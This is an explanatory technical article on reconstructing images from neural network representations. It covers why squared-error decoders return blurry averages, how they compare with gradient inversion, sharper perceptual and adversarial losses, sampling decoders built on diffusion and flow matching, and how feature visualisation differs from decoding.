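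### Why the output is an average

The squared error determines what the best possible decoder returns. Take one representation $\phi$ and let $m = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \phi]$ be the average of all natural images that produce it, weighted by how common they are. For any output $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - c \rVert^2 \mid \phi\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - m \rVert^2 \mid \phi\right] + \lVert m - c \rVert^2$$

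The cross term vanishes because deviations from the mean average to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on $c$, and the second is zero only when $c = m$. The best decoder therefore returns the mean, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image.

The first term is the error that no decoder can avoid, and it measures how much the preimages differ. Their average is sharp where they all agree, but it blurs an edge that could be in any of several places, so blur shows which details the layer has discarded.

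The average need not be a preimage. Suppose a toy layer outputs the larger of two pixels, as max pooling does, and the only pictures in the data that give an output of 4 are (4, 0) and (0, 4), which occur equally often. The decoder with the lowest average squared error returns (2, 2), with an error of 8 each time. Always returning (4, 0) would give an average error of 16. But the layer outputs 2 for (2, 2) instead of 4, so the decoder with the lowest error fails the re-encoding check.

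Real decoders only approximate this ideal. Almost every photograph has its own representation, so in practice a decoder averages over images with similar representations. A decoder that is too small or poorly trained will also produce blur. As a control, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet and the decoder together, so that the representation could adapt to reconstruction. With the same architecture, the errors from the higher layers were much lower. Much of the blur from those layers therefore comes from information that AlexNet discards when it learns to classify.

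Allakhverdov and colleagues used the same kind of decoder to compare two encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2. They have the same architecture, but SigLIP learned only to pair images with text, while SigLIP2 also learned tasks such as captioning and predicting masked parts of an image. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were better at all four image sizes. The added tasks are probably the reason, though SigLIP2 was also trained on multilingual data, while SigLIP's data were only in English.

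### What survives to the last layer

Dosovitskiy and Brox scored a reconstruction by its distance from the original photograph, divided by the average distance between two photographs in the test set. A score of 1 is no better than picking a photograph at random. They first tested HOG, a hand-designed description that counts the edge directions in each small cell of an image. Their decoder scored 0.24, compared with 0.63 for the gradient inversion from Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) and 0.61 for an earlier method for HOG.

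They then inverted AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, FC6, FC7 and FC8, the last of which holds the class scores. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked much like the photographs, with some loss of fine detail. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and FC6. Even from FC8, the decoder recovered the colours and the rough positions of large objects. Gradient inversion gave sharper images from the fully connected layers but lost the colours and positions.

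Gradient inversion loses colour even if the representation contains it, probably because colour has only a small effect on the deep layers. The search stops with some mismatch remaining, and a wrong colour may add little to it. A decoder can learn to use even a weak colour signal because its training penalises colour errors in full.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also altered representations before decoding them, to find out where the image information lies:

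- *Binarisation.* They set all the nonzero activations to one common value. This hardly changed the reconstructions from FC6 and FC7, so nearly all the information that the decoder uses there is in which neurons are active.
- *Dropout.* They set a random half of the activations to zero. This did more damage than binarisation, even in layers where AlexNet itself had trained with dropout. When they combined the two in FC6 and FC7, removing the weaker half of the activations did little harm, but removing a random half did a lot. The size of an activation may therefore indicate how much it matters.
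- *The top five classes.* They recoloured a photograph of a red apple green and blue, and the decoder reproduced the colours from the class scores. Setting the five highest scores to zero made little difference. Most of the image information was in the small scores of classes that the network considered unlikely.

These tests are more informative when the reconstruction stays good than when it gets worse. If it stays good, the remaining numbers must be enough to produce it. If it gets worse, the information may be gone, or the decoder may be unable to handle a kind of vector it wasn't trained on.

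### Each method wins on its own measure

The comparison on HOG partly favours the decoder because its training minimises the same error that the test measures, whereas gradient inversion only tries to match the representation. Dosovitskiy and Brox themselves say that this result is to be expected.

A year later, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) reported both errors for AlexNet. In each cell below, the first number is the error in the image and the second is the error in the representation after re-encoding. Both are percentages of the average distance between two random test examples.

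| | Last convolutional layer | FC6 | FC7 | FC8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient inversion | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
| 2015 decoder | 35 / – | 51 / – | 56 / – | 58 / – |
| Larger decoder, pixel error only | – | 46 / 79 | – | – |
| Larger decoder, combined loss | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |

The difference is clearest in the FC6 column. The decoder trained on pixel error has little more than half the image error of gradient inversion, but re-encoding its images gives representations four times as far from the target. When Dosovitskiy and Brox repeatedly re-encoded and decoded its output, the images quickly drifted from the original.

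Image error is also a poor guide to content. A blank image equal to the average of all the photographs would score about 71% on this scale, because the squared distance between two random photographs is on average twice the squared distance from a photograph to the mean. Gradient inversion from the fully connected layers produces pictures that clearly contain something, but it scores worse than the blank image because putting the right structures in the wrong places adds more error than leaving them out.

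For an encoder $\Phi$, a decoder trained on pixel error approximates a *left inverse*, which maps $\Phi(x)$ back to the original $x$. Gradient inversion instead approximates a *right inverse*, which maps a representation $\phi$ to any image that has that representation. If many images share a representation, no exact left inverse exists, but there can be many exact right inverses.

### What the decoder adds

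A decoder can also lower its error by guessing details that are not in the representation, using what it learned from its training photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders did this when they added colours to images reconstructed from greyscale descriptors. A correct guess lowers the error as much as recovered information would. The decoders sometimes left people grey and occasionally chose a wrong colour. The separate decoders for HOG and two other descriptors usually agreed on the colours, although the descriptors contained none, so agreement between decoders trained on the same photographs is no evidence that a representation contains what they show.

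HOG normalises its edge counts, which should remove absolute brightness, but the decoder still reproduced dark regions as dark. To check whether absolute brightness was getting through, Dosovitskiy and Brox multiplied the brightness of the input by 10 or by 0.1, and the reconstruction hardly changed. They suggest that the decoder infers brightness partly by adding up edges across the image, since a run of dark-to-light edges implies that one side is brighter. If so, some of the brightness can be inferred from the representation, unlike the colours.

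This makes it hard to interpret a reconstruction that looks typical. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) recoloured objects in photographs and reconstructed the images from successive stages of two networks, the object detector DETR and the classifier ViT. The new colours remained visible at every stage of ViT but faded in DETR. In reconstructions from a late stage of DETR, a stop sign recoloured green was red again and a giraffe recoloured grey was yellow.

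Rathjens and colleagues conclude that DETR converts colours into prototypes. The reconstructed images are also consistent with DETR simply discarding colour, because a decoder trained on ordinary photographs would still reconstruct stop signs in red. Both explanations imply that the actual colour is lost. A separate test supports this, since recolouring whole images left DETR's detection performance unchanged but lowered ViT's accuracy. The decoder, rather than DETR, may also have added the suit that appeared on a man wearing a tie and the second person who appeared beside a horse.

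The decoders from Rathjens and colleagues may be especially prone to such additions. Each is a chain of inverses, one trained for each stage to reconstruct the output of the stage before. A decoder trained directly on pixels tends to produce grey where information is missing. The chain instead has to fill the gap at an intermediate stage, with activations that later inverses turn into objects and colours. For the late DETR stage, the chain's pixel error was about 46% higher than the direct decoder's, and higher even than that of the average image. But its images were closer to real photographs, with an FID of 156 instead of 310.

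Atypical decoder output is better evidence of what a representation contains than typical output. Allakhverdov and colleagues swapped the red and blue channels of photographs and computed representations of both versions. From these pairs they fitted a single matrix that preserves lengths and angles and, like the colour swap, undoes itself when applied twice. When they applied this matrix to the representation of an ordinary photograph and decoded the result, the image had red and blue swapped. The colours must have come from the representation, because a decoder's bias towards usual colours would work against this outcome.

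### Sharper images from other losses

Squared pixel error favours blur even when a sharp image would look far more like the original. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of black and white stripes. A plain grey image is only half as far from the stripes as the same pattern shifted by one stripe. Their 2016 decoder therefore minimises a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{1} \lVert C(\hat{x}) - C(x) \rVert^2 - \lambda_{2} \log D(\hat{x}) + \lambda_{3} \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2$$

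where $\hat{x}$ is the decoder's output and $x$ is the photograph. The first term, a *perceptual loss*, compares the activations of the two images in another network $C$, which tolerates small shifts but is sensitive to edges and textures. The second is an *adversarial loss*. A discriminator $D$ trains alongside the decoder to tell its images from real photographs, and the decoder's loss falls when $D$ rates its output as real. The last term is the old pixel error, which mainly keeps training stable.

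Without the adversarial loss, the decoded images were noisy, because many unnatural images have the right activations in $C$. Without the perceptual loss, they were sharp but showed objects that were not in the photograph, because any realistic image that roughly fits the blurry average satisfies the other two terms. With all three terms, the images looked natural, and their main content remained stable over several rounds of re-encoding and decoding. The table shows that the error in images decoded from FC6 rose from 46% to 55%, while the error in the representation fell from 79% to 48%.

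*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) studies the general problem of restoring an image from incomplete information. It proves that, near the limit of what any method can achieve, making the output more realistic necessarily makes it less accurate on average, whatever the measure of accuracy. Some of the sharp details in such a reconstruction are invented, and a viewer can't tell which ones from a single image, whereas blur shows where information is missing.

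### Decoders that draw samples

One solution is to produce many sharp images for the same representation. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered feeding random noise into their decoder along with the representation, but their loss doesn't reward variety, so the decoder could ignore the noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi had already compared several results of gradient inversion. These are useful examples of preimages, but how often a search finds a certain kind of image doesn't show how common that kind is among natural preimages. A sampling decoder is meant to sample from the actual distribution $p(x \mid \phi)$.

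Samples will always look bad on pixel error. If the decoder is perfect, the original photograph and the sample are two independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected squared distance between them is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x - m \rVert^2$$

which is exactly twice the error of the average, as *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) notes. In the toy layer, picking (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random gives an average error of 16, compared with 8 for (2, 2). But each sample is a real preimage.

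Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, built an early decoder of this kind. It generates an image one pixel at a time, conditioning each pixel on the representation $\phi$ and the previous pixels. Training maximises $\log p(x \mid \phi)$, the log-probability of the actual image given its representation. Minimising squared error is the special case in which $p$ is a Gaussian with the same independent noise on every pixel.

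Their best example uses handwritten digits that have been randomly moved, rotated and stretched. One of their classifiers pools its activations over the whole image, which removes position. A squared-error decoder for this classifier produced little more than a blur. The samples showed digits in various places, but with the handwriting style and rotation of the original. The layer had kept both, but the squared-error decoder hid them by averaging over possible positions.

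The log-probability also puts a number on what a layer retains. The mutual information between image and representation, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is at least

$$H(x) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x \mid \phi)\right]$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the images and $p_\theta$ is the decoder's distribution. $H(x)$ is the same for every layer, so one can compare layers without knowing it. However, a better decoder raises the bound, so a low value may reflect a poor decoder as well as a poor representation. Nash and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how close their decoder is to the true distribution. For a deep layer of a classifier of small colour photographs, random samples re-encoded to representations about 40% further from the target than those of the closest training image.

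Later decoders model the distribution in other ways. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) uses invertible networks to separate what a representation contains from the variation it discards. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) uses a diffusion model, which learns to predict the noise in a noisy image and generates images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. They trained it with the representation as an extra input at every step, so each new noise pattern leads to a different image for the same representation.

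They checked fidelity by re-encoding each sample and ranking 50,000 real photographs by how close their representations were to the sample's. A sample is a good match if its source photograph ranks first. The source photograph's average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for four encoders trained without labels, and 5.65 for a classifier trained with labels.

### FeatInv: conditioning on a whole feature map

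The decoder of Bordes and colleagues takes a single vector, which for a convolutional network is usually an average over all positions. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) conditions a diffusion model on the grid of activations before this averaging. For ResNet-50, the grid has 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels each. FeatInv enlarges it to 32 by 32 positions, and a small convolutional network converts the channels into a form the diffusion model can use.

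The diffusion model is a version of the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion for small images, and its weights stay frozen. The trainable part is a ControlNet, a copy of parts of the generator that takes in the converted grid and adds its output to that of the frozen blocks. The added connections start at zero, so the generator initially works as before. Training uses the usual diffusion task of predicting the noise added to a photograph, given the photograph's activations. To draw a sample, FeatInv starts from random noise and takes 50 denoising steps. The text prompt is always the same and describes only a high-quality image.

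Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten per class, for each of three classifiers. Cosine similarity compares the activations of the original and its reconstruction at each position, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Classifier | Cosine similarity | Same top class | Original's top class in top five | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 87% | 12.3 |
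| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 94% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 95% | 11.6 |

The samples from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely resemble the originals in layout, colour and detail. Those from ResNet-50 mostly show the right kind of object in the right place, but with less accurate colours and textures. The samples don't depend on quirks of one network. SwinV2 assigned the original's top class to 65% of the samples made from ResNet-50's activations, slightly more than ResNet-50 itself did.

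Class agreement is limited evidence of how well the decoder works. Each classifier computes its prediction from this grid, so an exact preimage would always keep the class, but between 19% and 37% of the samples do not. The generator can also do nearly as well without any activations. When Neukirch and colleagues prompted it with only the name of a class, ResNet-50 recognised the class 68% of the time, and the other two classifiers did so 71% and 72% of the time. So for ResNet-50, class agreement alone doesn't show that the decoder passes on more than the class. The cosine similarity and the visible match in layout are better evidence that it does.

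Neukirch and colleagues also trained versions on the averaged activations. Cosine similarity fell to between 0.09 and 0.18, and the top class matched for only 18–23% of samples. They take this as a reason not to rely on averaged representations. Averaging removes the layout, but the classifiers' final layers also receive only the average, so it contains everything needed to determine the class. The failure must therefore lie largely in how this decoder uses the average. Bordes and colleagues trained a diffusion model on averaged representations and obtained much more faithful samples.

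### A flow that starts from the average

In November 2026, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, combined the averaging decoder with a sampler. Their application is a camera that runs the first part of a network and sends only the activations to a server. They want to recover images that people and other vision models can use. Their method relies on *flow matching*, which trains a network to move points from a simple starting distribution to the distribution of real images. It works on compressed image codes from an existing autoencoder:

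1. Record the representation $\phi$ and the compressed code $z_1$ of each training photograph.
2. Train a network $\mu(\phi)$ to predict $z_1$ with squared error. By the derivation above, it learns the average code for each representation.
3. Train a second network to predict how the actual codes scatter around this average. It outputs a matrix $A$ that links values at nearby positions, so that an edge with an uncertain position varies as a whole.
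4. Draw a starting point $z_0 = \mu(\phi) + A\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise.
5. Pick a random point $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t z_1$ on the straight line from $z_0$ to $z_1$, and train a third network to predict the direction $z_1 - z_0$ from $z_t$, $t$, the representation and the amount of uncertainty at each position. This network starts from the weights of Stable Diffusion.
6. To sample, draw a new $z_0$, follow the predicted direction from $t=0$ to $t=1$ in small steps, and convert the resulting code into an image.

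The number of steps determines whether the output is an average or a sample. At the start, the network knows $z_0$ but not which of the possible codes is the right one, so the best prediction it can make points to their average. A single large step lands there. With smaller steps, the point gradually commits to one of the possibilities. On ConvNeXt the results were as follows:

| | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID | Distance after re-encoding |
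|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 21.87 | 0.421 | 50.8 | 0.105 |
| 20 network evaluations | 20.78 | 0.171 | 4.2 | 0.052 |

PSNR measures pixel accuracy on a logarithmic scale, and LPIPS estimates how different two images look to people. The average is more accurate pixel by pixel, but it looks worse and its representation is twice as far from the target. Here a single trained model produces the same pattern seen in AlexNet ten years earlier.

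PSNR drops by only 1.1 points here. Perfect samples should have twice the squared error of a perfect average, which would lower PSNR by about 3 points. Part of the difference may arise because the method averages compressed codes, not pixels. The samples may also vary less than the true preimages do.

Perera and colleagues changed one component at a time to see which mattered. Starting from pure noise increased the re-encoding distance from 0.052 to 0.060. Starting from the average plus the same amount of noise everywhere gave 0.055, so the detailed model of uncertainty adds only a little. Hiding the representation from the third network raised the distance to 0.070. They retrained FeatInv in the same setting as their own method, and its distance was larger on all five networks tested, for example 0.073 on ConvNeXt. On the classifier Swin, however, every method's images were far from the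 target, with distances of at least 0.566. The new method was slightly worse there than the best earlier one.

Realistic samples can hide a loss of information that a squared-error decoder would show as blur. When Perera and colleagues compressed ConvNeXt's activations heavily, PSNR fell from 20.8 to 16.8, so the samples resembled the originals much less. But FID only rose to 10.3, so the samples were still far more realistic than the one-step average from uncompressed activations.

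### Reading invariance from variation

When a sampling decoder produces several samples from one representation, Bordes and colleagues treat whatever all the samples share as encoded in the representation and whatever varies as lost. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) applies the same decoder and rule to a network that predicts the representations of hidden parts of an image.

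Bordes and colleagues used the rule to examine encoders that learn without labels. This training rewards an encoder for giving similar representations to altered copies of a photograph, such as crops or greyscale versions. Researchers usually train the encoder with a small extra network on top, called the projector, and discard it afterwards. Samples from the projector's output varied widely, while samples from the layer below, which researchers keep, all preserved details such as an animal's pose and size. The invariance that training rewards is therefore mostly in the projector.

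The rule can fail in both directions. A property the samples share, such as the green of grass, may come from the decoder's prior rather than from the representation. To test this, one can change the property in the input and check whether the samples change with it. When Bordes and colleagues made a photograph grey, rescaled the object or changed the colours of the background, the samples from the layer below the projector changed to match, so the layer encodes these properties. The samples did not follow when they shifted the photograph vertically.

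Samples may also vary because the decoder makes poor use of its input. Bordes and colleagues found that samples varied more for the classifier trained with labels, and concluded that this classifier retains less about backgrounds and style. That is plausible, but the classifier's samples also matched their targets less well, with an average rank of 5.65, so decoder error may explain some of the variation. Variation in a property is good evidence that the representation is invariant to it only if the samples pass the re-encoding check.

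Neukirch and colleagues use a decoder to show what one component of a representation stands for. They reduce the component to a quarter of its strength, decode the original and altered representations from the same random noise, and measure which pixels change. They repeat this with five noise patterns and take the median. For photographs of indigo buntings, three components of ConvNeXt's activations corresponded to the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches. Strengthening a component worked less well than weakening it, possibly because it produced larger activations than the decoder was trained on. Dosovitskiy and Brox also decoded vectors with a single active neuron, which are even further from anything a photograph produces.

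## Why the two methods disagree about the same unit

Gradient ascent and a learned decoder can give different images for the same unit even when both work perfectly. An example with only two pixels shows why.

### Two correlated pixels

Suppose the left pixel $x_1$ and the right pixel $x_2$ follow a joint Gaussian distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.9. When the left pixel is bright, the right one usually is too. The unit's activation is $s(x) = x_1$, so it doesn't depend on the right pixel.

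The gradient of $s$ is $(1, 0)$ everywhere. Starting from zero with the limit $\lVert x \rVert \le a$, gradient ascent therefore moves along the first axis until it reaches $(a, 0)$. Brightening the right pixel would use part of the allowed norm without raising the activation.

A squared-error decoder that receives only the unit's value $a$ returns the conditional mean, by the derivation in the previous section. The left pixel must be $a$. The right pixel averages

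$$\mathbb{E}[x_2 \mid x_1 = a] = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x_1, x_2)}{\operatorname{var}(x_1)}\, a = 0.9a$$

so the decoder's answer is $(a, 0.9a)$.

Now give ascent the true distribution of the data as its prior. The log-density is $-\tfrac12 x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$ plus a constant, where

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

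The search maximises $\beta x_1 - \tfrac12 x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the activation relative to the prior. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$x = \beta\, \Sigma \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \beta \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

This points in the same direction as the decoder's answer, and with $\beta = a$ the two are identical.

The quantity $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the mean relative to the spread of the data in that direction. For $a = 2$, it is $4/0.19 \approx 21.1$ at $(2, 0)$ and $(4 - 6.48 + 3.24)/0.19 = 4$ at $(2, 1.8)$. The ratio of the densities is $e^{(21.1 - 4)/2}$, so plain ascent's answer, $(2, 0)$, is about 5,000 times less probable in the data. Both points have an activation of exactly 2, so a re-encoding check cannot distinguish them.

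A weaker prior gives an answer in between. If the search maximises $\beta x_1 - \tfrac12 \lVert x \rVert^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2} x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$, the solution satisfies

$$\frac{x_2}{x_1} = \frac{0.9\lambda}{\lambda + 0.19}$$

The ratio is 0 without the prior, 0.31 at $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.76 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.88 at $\lambda = 10$. As the prior gets stronger, the right pixel brightens, although the unit's activation still doesn't depend on that pixel.

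### What drives a unit and what accompanies it

Plain ascent finds changes to the input that raise the unit's activation, while the decoder shows what ordinary inputs look like when the activation has a given value. A strong prior makes ascent behave more like the decoder. The spectrum of priors in *Feature Visualization* reflects this trade-off.

It is tempting to conclude that ascent shows the truth about the unit and the decoder adds clutter. A second example shows why this is too simple. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, consider pictures that are the sum of a signal $y$, which appears only in the left pixel, and a distractor $\epsilon$, which adds the same amount to both:

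$$x = y \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \epsilon \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A unit that recovers $y$ has to compute $x_1 - x_2$, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. Ascent therefore produces a bright left pixel and a dark right one. But the darkness on the right isn't part of the signal, because the unit uses that pixel only to subtract the distractor. If the distractor is independent of the signal and averages zero, a decoder given the unit's value returns $(y, 0)$, which is the signal.

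Kindermans and colleagues call the weight vector $w$ the *filter* and the direction in which the data vary with the output the *pattern*. For a linear unit $s = w^\top x$, the pattern is

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}[x, s]}{\sigma_s^2} = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

Gradient ascent changes the input along the filter $w$, while the decoder's output varies along the pattern $\Sigma w$. These directions match only if multiplying $w$ by $\Sigma$ leaves its direction unchanged, for example when the pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the first example, the filter is $(1, 0)$ and the pattern is $(1, 0.9)$.

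One test of how much this matters in a real network used the image classifier VGG-16. For each neuron, the test took the inputs from the layer below, subtracted the part that a candidate direction accounts for, and measured how well the remainder still predicted the neuron's output. The better the direction, the worse the prediction. The neuron's filter did fairly well in the first layer, but in higher layers it was not much better than a random direction. Patterns estimated from data did far better. The comparison favours the patterns because they are fitted to this criterion, but that doesn't explain why the filters did so poorly. The test covers one layer at a time, so it is only indirect evidence about gradient ascent all the way back to the pixels.

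The usual way of interpreting sparse-autoencoder features can mistake a correlate for a cause. Researchers usually interpret such a feature in a vision transformer by looking at the image patches where it is most active. However, the transformer mixes information across the whole image, so the active patch need not contain what caused the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, instead used attribution methods to trace each activation back to the patches that drive it. One CLIP feature that looked like an open-mouth detector also needed eyes and a nose, so they describe it as a "roaring face" feature. When they inserted patches into images, those chosen by attribution were better at restoring or suppressing activations than those where the features were most active.

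A decoder for this feature would presumably show a whole roaring face. The picture would be accurate, but it alone wouldn't reveal which parts of the face the feature needs. Similarly, in the two-pixel example, we can discover that the right pixel is irrelevant only by changing it and seeing that the activation stays the same.

### Maximum, average and sample

A third option is to draw many inputs instead of computing one. Zhou and colleagues propose drawing them from the *exponentially tilted* distribution

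$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images and $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every image keeps its natural probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its activation. At $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary distribution of images, and the mean activation rises as $\beta$ increases.

In the first two-pixel example, completing the square shows that $q_\beta$ is a Gaussian centred at $(\beta, 0.9\beta)$ with the same spread as the data. With $\beta = 2$, typical draws would be $(1.4, 1.1)$, $(2.2, 1.7)$ and $(2.9, 2.8)$.

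| Procedure | What it returns | Two-pixel example, activation around 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent with a norm limit | Maximum of $s(x)$ within the limit | $(2, 0)$ |
| Ascent with the data as prior | Maximum of $p(x)e^{\beta s(x)}$ | $(2, 1.8)$ |
| Squared-error decoder | Average of $p(x)$ at the given activation | $(2, 1.8)$ |
| Sampling | Draws from $p(x)e^{\beta s(x)}$ | Points scattered around $(2, 1.8)$ |

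The second and third rows agree only because a Gaussian has its peak at its mean. Ascent with a hand-written penalty also belongs in the second row, because maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the peak of $e^{s(x) - \lambda R(x)}$. The penalty takes the place of the distribution of images.

The reason for choosing this distribution is that no other stays closer to the data at the same mean activation. "Closer" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log (q/p)]$, which is zero when $q$ and $p$ are the same and positive otherwise. Choose $\beta$ so that $q_\beta$ has mean activation $m$, and let $q$ be any distribution with a mean activation of at least $m$. Since $\log(q_\beta / p) = \beta s - \log Z(\beta)$,

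$$\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \Vert q_\beta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z(\beta)$$

For $q_\beta$ itself, the divergence is $\beta m - \log Z(\beta)$. Subtracting gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p) - \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta \Vert p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \Vert q_\beta) + \beta\left(\mathbb{E}_q[s] - m\right) \ge 0$$

and the difference is zero only if $q = q_\beta$.

The tilt changes only how often each level of activation occurs. Two images with the same activation get the same factor, so their relative frequencies stay as they are in the data. Any further change would move the distribution away from the data without raising the mean activation. At each level of activation, the tilted distribution therefore draws from the same images that the decoder averages.

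Keeping only inputs above a threshold, as researchers do when they select dataset examples, diverges more from the data than tilting does for the same mean activation. In the two-pixel example, a mean activation of 2 requires discarding every picture with $x_1$ below about 1.57, which leaves 6% of the data. The divergence from the data is then 2.85, compared with 2 for the tilted distribution.

In practice the prior $p$ comes from a generative model, so the samples stay close to what that model learned. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a diffusion model trained on ImageNet with one trained only on faces, one automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed. Neither score measures the more serious risk, that the images suggest a different meaning for the feature. Zhou and colleagues say that such explanations hold relative to the chosen prior.

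### Why a maximum can be atypical

Using probability to judge how natural a point is, as with the Mahalanobis distances above, is reasonable with two pixels but fails with thousands. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet nobody will ever see it because sequences with about 600 heads are so much more numerous.

The same happens with Gaussian data. In $d$ dimensions with independent coordinates of variance 1, the density is highest at zero. But each coordinate adds about 1 to the squared length, so nearly all samples are at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the peak. Zhou and colleagues give the bound

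$$\mathbb{P}\left(\lVert x \rVert \le \tfrac12 \sqrt{d}\right) \le e^{-9d/64}$$

For $d = 1{,}000$, the chance that a sample is even halfway to the peak is below $10^{-61}$. Small random errors in the search do not help, because they only scatter the results around the peak.

Suppose the two-pixel pictures have 1,000 additional pixels that are independent of the unit and of each other. Ascent with the true prior and the decoder both return $(2, 1.8, 0, \dots, 0)$. The squared Mahalanobis distance of this picture is still 4, compared with about 1,002 for an ordinary picture. The synthesised picture therefore has a far higher density than almost any picture in the data, but it doesn't look like any of them because the added pixels are all the same grey. Only the samples have the normal amount of variation.

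Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, observed this in image generators. Starting from a partly noised image, they compared ordinary samples of the clean image with clean images found by searching for especially high density. The samples looked like photographs. The high-density images were blank when the starting image was very noisy, blurry at low noise, and cartoon-like at moderate noise, even though the training data contained no cartoons. With a model trained on small photographs, they drew 512 ordinary samples at each noise level, and none had a higher likelihood than the high-density image.

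The search finds the exact peak only for Gaussian data, so even more probable images may exist. Two further tests suggest that images with less detail are more probable under these models. Blurring photographs of faces always increased their likelihood, and stronger blur increased it more. Likelihood also had a 97% correlation with how little information an image contained, measured by the size of its compressed file. Fine detail can take so many forms that any particular version is improbable.

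These experiments involved no unit, so they isolate the effect of taking a maximum. They imply that a better prior is not enough to make gradient ascent produce a natural-looking image. Even with a perfect model of photographs, the most probable image that activates a unit could be a smooth cartoon.

### Decoding a single active unit

If a squared-error decoder returns averages, decoding one class unit should give something like the average image of the class. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this on AlexNet. They switched on one neuron in the last layer, set the other 999 to zero and decoded the result. Each decoded image looked more like an average of all the images in the class than a stereotypical example, such as a typical apple for the "apple" neuron. The images were somewhat interpretable for some classes and less so for others.

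This fits the theory, but it is weaker support than it seems, because it was a visual impression and the decoder did not receive the unit's value alone. Suppose a layer has two units, one for each pixel of the two-pixel example. A decoder trained on both values learns to copy them, so setting the first unit to 2 and the second to 0 yields $(2, 0)$, as plain ascent does. The zero sets the right pixel's value to 0 rather than leaving it unspecified. To get $(2, 1.8)$, one would have to set the second unit to 1.8, its average when the first is 2.

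The AlexNet decoder probably produced something closer to an average because AlexNet's class scores can be negative, which makes zero a middling value. A vector with one high score and 999 middling ones identifies a class but gives little information about a particular photograph. However, no photograph produces such a vector, so the decoder is extrapolating and its output may not be the conditional mean.

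Dosovitskiy and Brox also tried other vectors that do not come from any image. Blending the representations of two photographs gave a simple overlay of the two pictures at the last convolutional layer, but a smooth morph from one to the other at FC6. They also made random vectors by drawing each neuron's activation independently from the values it takes on real images, which destroys the correlations between neurons. In the two-pixel example, this would often produce pairs such as $(1, -1)$, which almost never occur in the data.

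The images decoded from these random vectors had low contrast, possibly because the correlations were missing. Images from the convolutional layer resembled abstract art, while those from the fully connected layers looked fairly realistic. When the researchers instead trained the encoder and decoder together, random vectors gave much less natural images. They concluded that inverting AlexNet requires a strong image prior, which the decoder learns. A realistic decoded image is therefore not evidence that its vector represents anything meaningful in the network.

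### From tennis court to tennis ball

Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model to draw approximate samples from the tilted distribution for a sparse-autoencoder feature of DINOv3, a recent image encoder, and sorted the samples by activation. Images with low activations showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no clear ball. Images with high activations consistently showed a prominent tennis ball, with more varied surroundings.

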